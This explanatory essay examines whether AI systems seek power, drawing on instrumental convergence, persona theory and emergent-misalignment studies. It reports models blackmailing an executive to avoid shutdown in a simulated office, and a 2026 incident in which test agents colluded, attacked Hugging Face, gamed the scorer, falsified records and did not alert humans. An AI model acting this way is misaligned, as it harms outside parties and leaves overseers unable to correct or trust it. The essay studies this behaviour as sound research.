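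The thesis is about what is possible, so we can't use it alone to predict the goals that AI systems will have. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker accepts something very close to it, arguing that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and concludes that a clever machine need not want power. The worry about power-seeking comes from the second claim, that a system could seek power as a means to something else.

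Instrumental convergence is the idea that some means are useful for nearly any end. Stephen Omohundro described several such means in 2008, and Bostrom developed the idea. Whether a system is supposed to cure a disease or manufacture paperclips, it will usually do better if it stays switched on and has more money and computing power.

An agent can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no survival instinct. Suppose it can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is a random ranking of the ten outcomes, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the better choice for nine goals in ten. If staying on keeps 99 outcomes available, it is better for 99 goals in 100. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved more general theorems of this kind about agents that always make the best choice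 for their goals.

### Objections to instrumental convergence

The example assumes that goals are chosen at random, but developers try to train systems that accept being switched off, which amounts to choosing from the one in ten goals that allow this. We can't use the theorems to predict how often developers will succeed.

Even with random goals, the effect may be limited. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory and found that random desires make an agent more likely to keep its options open and protect its existing desires. He did not find a general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

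Power can also be useful to an agent that never pursues it. Most people would get more of what they want if they robbed a bank without being caught, but very few try, because they might fail and because they have other goals and principles that rule it out. An AI system with several goals, or with firm limits on how it may pursue them, could behave the same way.

Drexler objects that the argument assumes a system that acts on final goals rather than merely reasoning about them, a condition he says many writers forget. How long the goal lasts also matters. If an agent's only goal is to finish a report today, all ten outcomes in the example may be equally good once the report is done, and it has no reason to prefer staying on. Drexler would organise large projects so that some systems propose plans, people choose between them, and other systems carry out limited tasks. So great capability doesn't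 require one agent with a lasting goal, though companies may still choose a more independent agent if it is cheaper.

The AI researcher Nate Soares replies to this type of objection in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He argues that a system that can complete a long task has to notice when things go wrong and find ways round each obstacle, and that this is what wanting something means in the behavioural sense, whatever goes on inside the system. One reader answered that he could devise a plan for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply was that this changes the question from whether a system can do one thing without wanting that thing to whether it can do anything without wanting anything at all.

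Both sides have a point, because planning and acting are different. A system can write a plan and stop. Carrying it out over several days requires the persistence that Soares describes, and Laplane's patients suggest that people can lose this persistence and still reason. So the case for instrumental convergence is weak for a chatbot that answers one question at a time and stronger for an agent that works on its own for a week, though even that agent might seek resources only until the week is over.

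### What shapes a language model

Arguments about possible minds are little help in predicting how a particular system will behave, so we need to look at how developers make it. In his November 2025 essay *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Karpathy compares what evolution optimised in animals with what companies optimise in language models.

| Pressure | What Karpathy thinks it produces |
|---|---|
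| Survival in a dangerous physical world | self-preservation, fear, anger |
| Natural selection | drives for power, status and reproduction |
| Life in groups | bonding, coalitions, attention to what others think |
| Imitation of human text | an ability to take on any style found in the training data |
| Rewards for completing tasks | a tendency to guess what is behind the task and collect the reward |
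| Tests of which version users return to | flattery |

The top three rows describe animals and the bottom three describe language models. Karpathy offers no measurements, and the list leaves out training meant to make models honest or harmless. But it gives a reason for each expected motive, which the inferences from clever people and savants do not. It also suggests which problems to look for, since a system shaped by the bottom three rows would be more likely to flatter its users or exploit a badly designed test than to fight for rank.

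Karpathy considers animals and language models fundamentally different, but says the models are still rooted in animal intelligence because they learn from human writing. That writing is full of people who are ambitious, jealous or afraid of death. Models learn these patterns and can reproduce them when the context prompts it, which Drexler calls the *mimicry channel*. An analogy with people may therefore hold in part for language models because they imitate us, rather than because they are intelligent.

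### Characters and the models that play them

In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) suggest that a chatbot is playing a character and that we should not attribute the character's beliefs and desires to the model. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a person thinks of an object and keeps to it throughout, but a language model may not have settled on one. If we ask it to reveal the answer several times from the same point in the game, it can name different objects, all consistent with its earlier answers. It is as though the model were keeping several characters available, each with its own object in mind.

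On this account, a chatbot that begs its user not to switch it off need not want to survive. It is continuing a conversation as a character might, and its training data contain many stories in which computers say such things. Shanahan and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because if the system can send emails or move money, a character that acts to save itself could do as much harm as a frightened person.

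The *persona selection model* offers an explanation for why most chatbots have a fairly stable character. As *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes it, a language model first learns to simulate the many characters in its training data, and later training brings out and refines one of them. That character's traits then explain much of the model's behaviour. But the theory doesn't predict how coherent the character will be after further training, or whether its traits will explain everything the model does.

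### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can test these ideas by changing one small part of a model's training and seeing what else changes. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) *fine-tuned* (further trained) a chatbot on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

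Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the reported rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. In a control experiment, they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared. So the flawed code can't be the whole explanation, and what it implied about its author seems to matter too.

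This resembles the way a reader judges an author more than the way a person changes. A programmer who picks up careless habits doesn't start admiring tyrants. But if an author slips dangerous advice into a book that readers trust, we form a low opinion of the author and expect the worst from them on other subjects. On what Nadaf calls the *inference* account, fine-tuning revises the model's picture of who is speaking, and the model gives every later answer as that speaker.

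In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with four open models, which they trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and another model judged the answers. Between 17 and 35 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on the harmful advice, compared with at most 0.42 per cent (one answer in 240) after training on good advice about the same subjects.

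They then looked inside the models for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm or requests for an "evil" chatbot. Strengthening one feature in a model that had received no harmful training made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. Weakening a feature in a misaligned model could cut the rate to about 1 per cent. Only a fifth of the features they selected as likely candidates had such an effect, but features chosen at random almost never did.

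These features responded to web pages about villains, domination and harmful power. Vetter and colleagues tested whether models learn to be villains from such material. They found that training on the pages themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. So the format of the training text, or its machine-written style, seems to matter as well as its content.

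Nadaf's results also suggest that the model already has the character before fine-tuning. He had an unmodified model process identical answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. From the difference in the model's internal activity, he obtained a small set of directions that were similar for four unrelated subjects. When he blocked those directions throughout harmful fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When he added them to the unmodified model, the rate rose as high as 45.4 per cent.

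All this comes from one model, and the blocking isn't a clean cure because it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on. Nadaf's fine-tuned models also didn't reproduce the contrast between flawed code and the same code for a course. Their misaligned answers ranged from 1.8 to 5.2 per cent with the flawed code and from 4.5 to 8 per cent with the educational version, the reverse of the original contrast. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a competing explanation from Soligo and colleagues, who argue that becoming bad in general is easier to learn in training than becoming bad at one thing.

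The experiments show that a language model's tendencies can occur together in groups that resemble human characters. This gives some support for using what we know about characters to predict what a model will do. The results don't support treating the model as a person with that character, because even the worst of these fine-tuned models gave acceptable answers more often than misaligned answers.

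### Blackmail in a simulated office

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, tested how models would act when threatened with replacement. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a model managed emails at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

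In the comparison condition with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, blackmail almost disappeared, so the models were responding to the situation. But several models still attempted blackmail when replacement was the only threat and nothing in the emails conflicted with their goals. Imitation of human characters explains this better than instrumental convergence does, because a person in a story would fight to keep their position even if a successor with the same goals would do the job just as well.

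Critics called the scenario contrived. The emails gave the model a secret, a deadline and almost no alternative to blackmail, and a model trained on fiction might continue the story as if it were a thriller. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that this could have influenced the results. They also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This counts against the idea that models blackmail only because they realise the scenario is not real. However, the researchers did not control what the model wrote, so the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

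*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, criticises research on scheming AI more broadly. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and were quick to see human meanings in them. Later analysis found that many of the signs made by one of those apes, Nim Chimpsky, repeated what his teachers had just signed. The paper calls for clear hypotheses, proper control conditions and more care with words like "scheming". The blackmail study did have controls, so it meets part of this criticism, but those controls don't justify calling the behaviour self-preservation.

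### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Without a script, about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The non-profit METR, which studies the risks of AI systems, sent two of its staff to investigate with the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

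The main conclusion about motives is that the agents mostly wanted to understand how the test scored them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, so they looked for a way to make the scoring system pass them anyway. They hoped to find clues about the scoring system at Hugging Face. An AI model examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled the reasons it found, allowing several per agent.

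| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

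The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main reason for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully.

The agents also wrongly concluded from a research paper that the scorer would read the record of how they reached their answers and disqualify them for cheating. According to the investigators, OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they already had. Much of their effort was therefore unnecessary, which illustrates why we can't infer an agent's motive from its actions without knowing what it believed.

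Little of this looks like a struggle for rank. Some agents coordinated hundreds of others, but the one that started the message board handed its research to a newcomer with more time left. Many agents risked their own tasks to get information for the rest. After others urged one of them to end its run for an experiment, it noted that its own prospects were probably near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." An animal with a survival instinct would find such a sacrifice much harder. The agent's conclusion is easier to explain if staying in operation was only a means to passing the test, as instrumental convergence would suggest.

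The agents' interest in infrastructure and login details also fits instrumental convergence, since they often had no clear idea how these would be useful. But helping other agents is not on the usual list of convergent goals. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so training may explain that behavior better. The investigators did not look into this.

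Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but most carried on. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, because it thought this was probably unwanted contact or social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). In about 1,300 records, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

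The incident is strong evidence that a capable system can do harm without being ambitious. Hundreds of these agents broke into a real company's servers to pass a test, and as far as anyone can tell, they did not want to rule anything. Boudry's description of AI goals as narrow and dependent on context fits them quite well, but having a narrow goal did not limit what they did to achieve it.

### What reasoning and behaviour can establish

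A model's written reasoning is useful evidence about its motives, but it isn't a direct view of them. People's explanations of their own choices have the same weakness. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they cited the fabric's quality, and nobody mentioned position.

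Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran a similar test on AI models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. So a motive that appears in a model's reasoning is some evidence that the model has it, but the model could also have motives that don't appear there.

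In the Hugging Face investigation, too, other models did most of the reading. The records were much too long for the three investigators to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was describing, which could make the agent's motives look better than they were. They could not rule out that it had lied. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, says in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) that he had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change with future models.

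Behaviour can support one interpretation of an agent's motives when other motives would not predict it. The agents' leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack once other agents found no connection. We would expect an agent that wanted Hugging Face's data for its own sake to carry on. The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, which a human investigator could read. This suggests they were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people.

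Even so, the agents might have had a general goal of getting high scores, followed instructions from other agents, or slipped into the role of a hacking team like those in their training data. Any of these would have produced much the same messages in July. To tell them apart, researchers would have to rerun the same model, changing one thing at a time. If the agents still attacked after being told truthfully how the scoring worked, high scores could not be their main motive. If agents working alone behaved just as badly, that would rule out peer influence as the main cause.

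Wijk and colleagues could not run these experiments because they had no access to the unreleased model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents involved. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to trace misbehaviour to the training that reinforced it, and estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

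Even a well-designed rerun tests only the conditions researchers think of. *Knowingly Wrong* cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who tried several methods of removing emergent misalignment. The models then passed general tests, but still gave misaligned answers when a question resembled their original training data. A model's good behaviour in one setting is therefore limited evidence about its behaviour in another, particularly if the second setting is closer to the training that made it misbehave.
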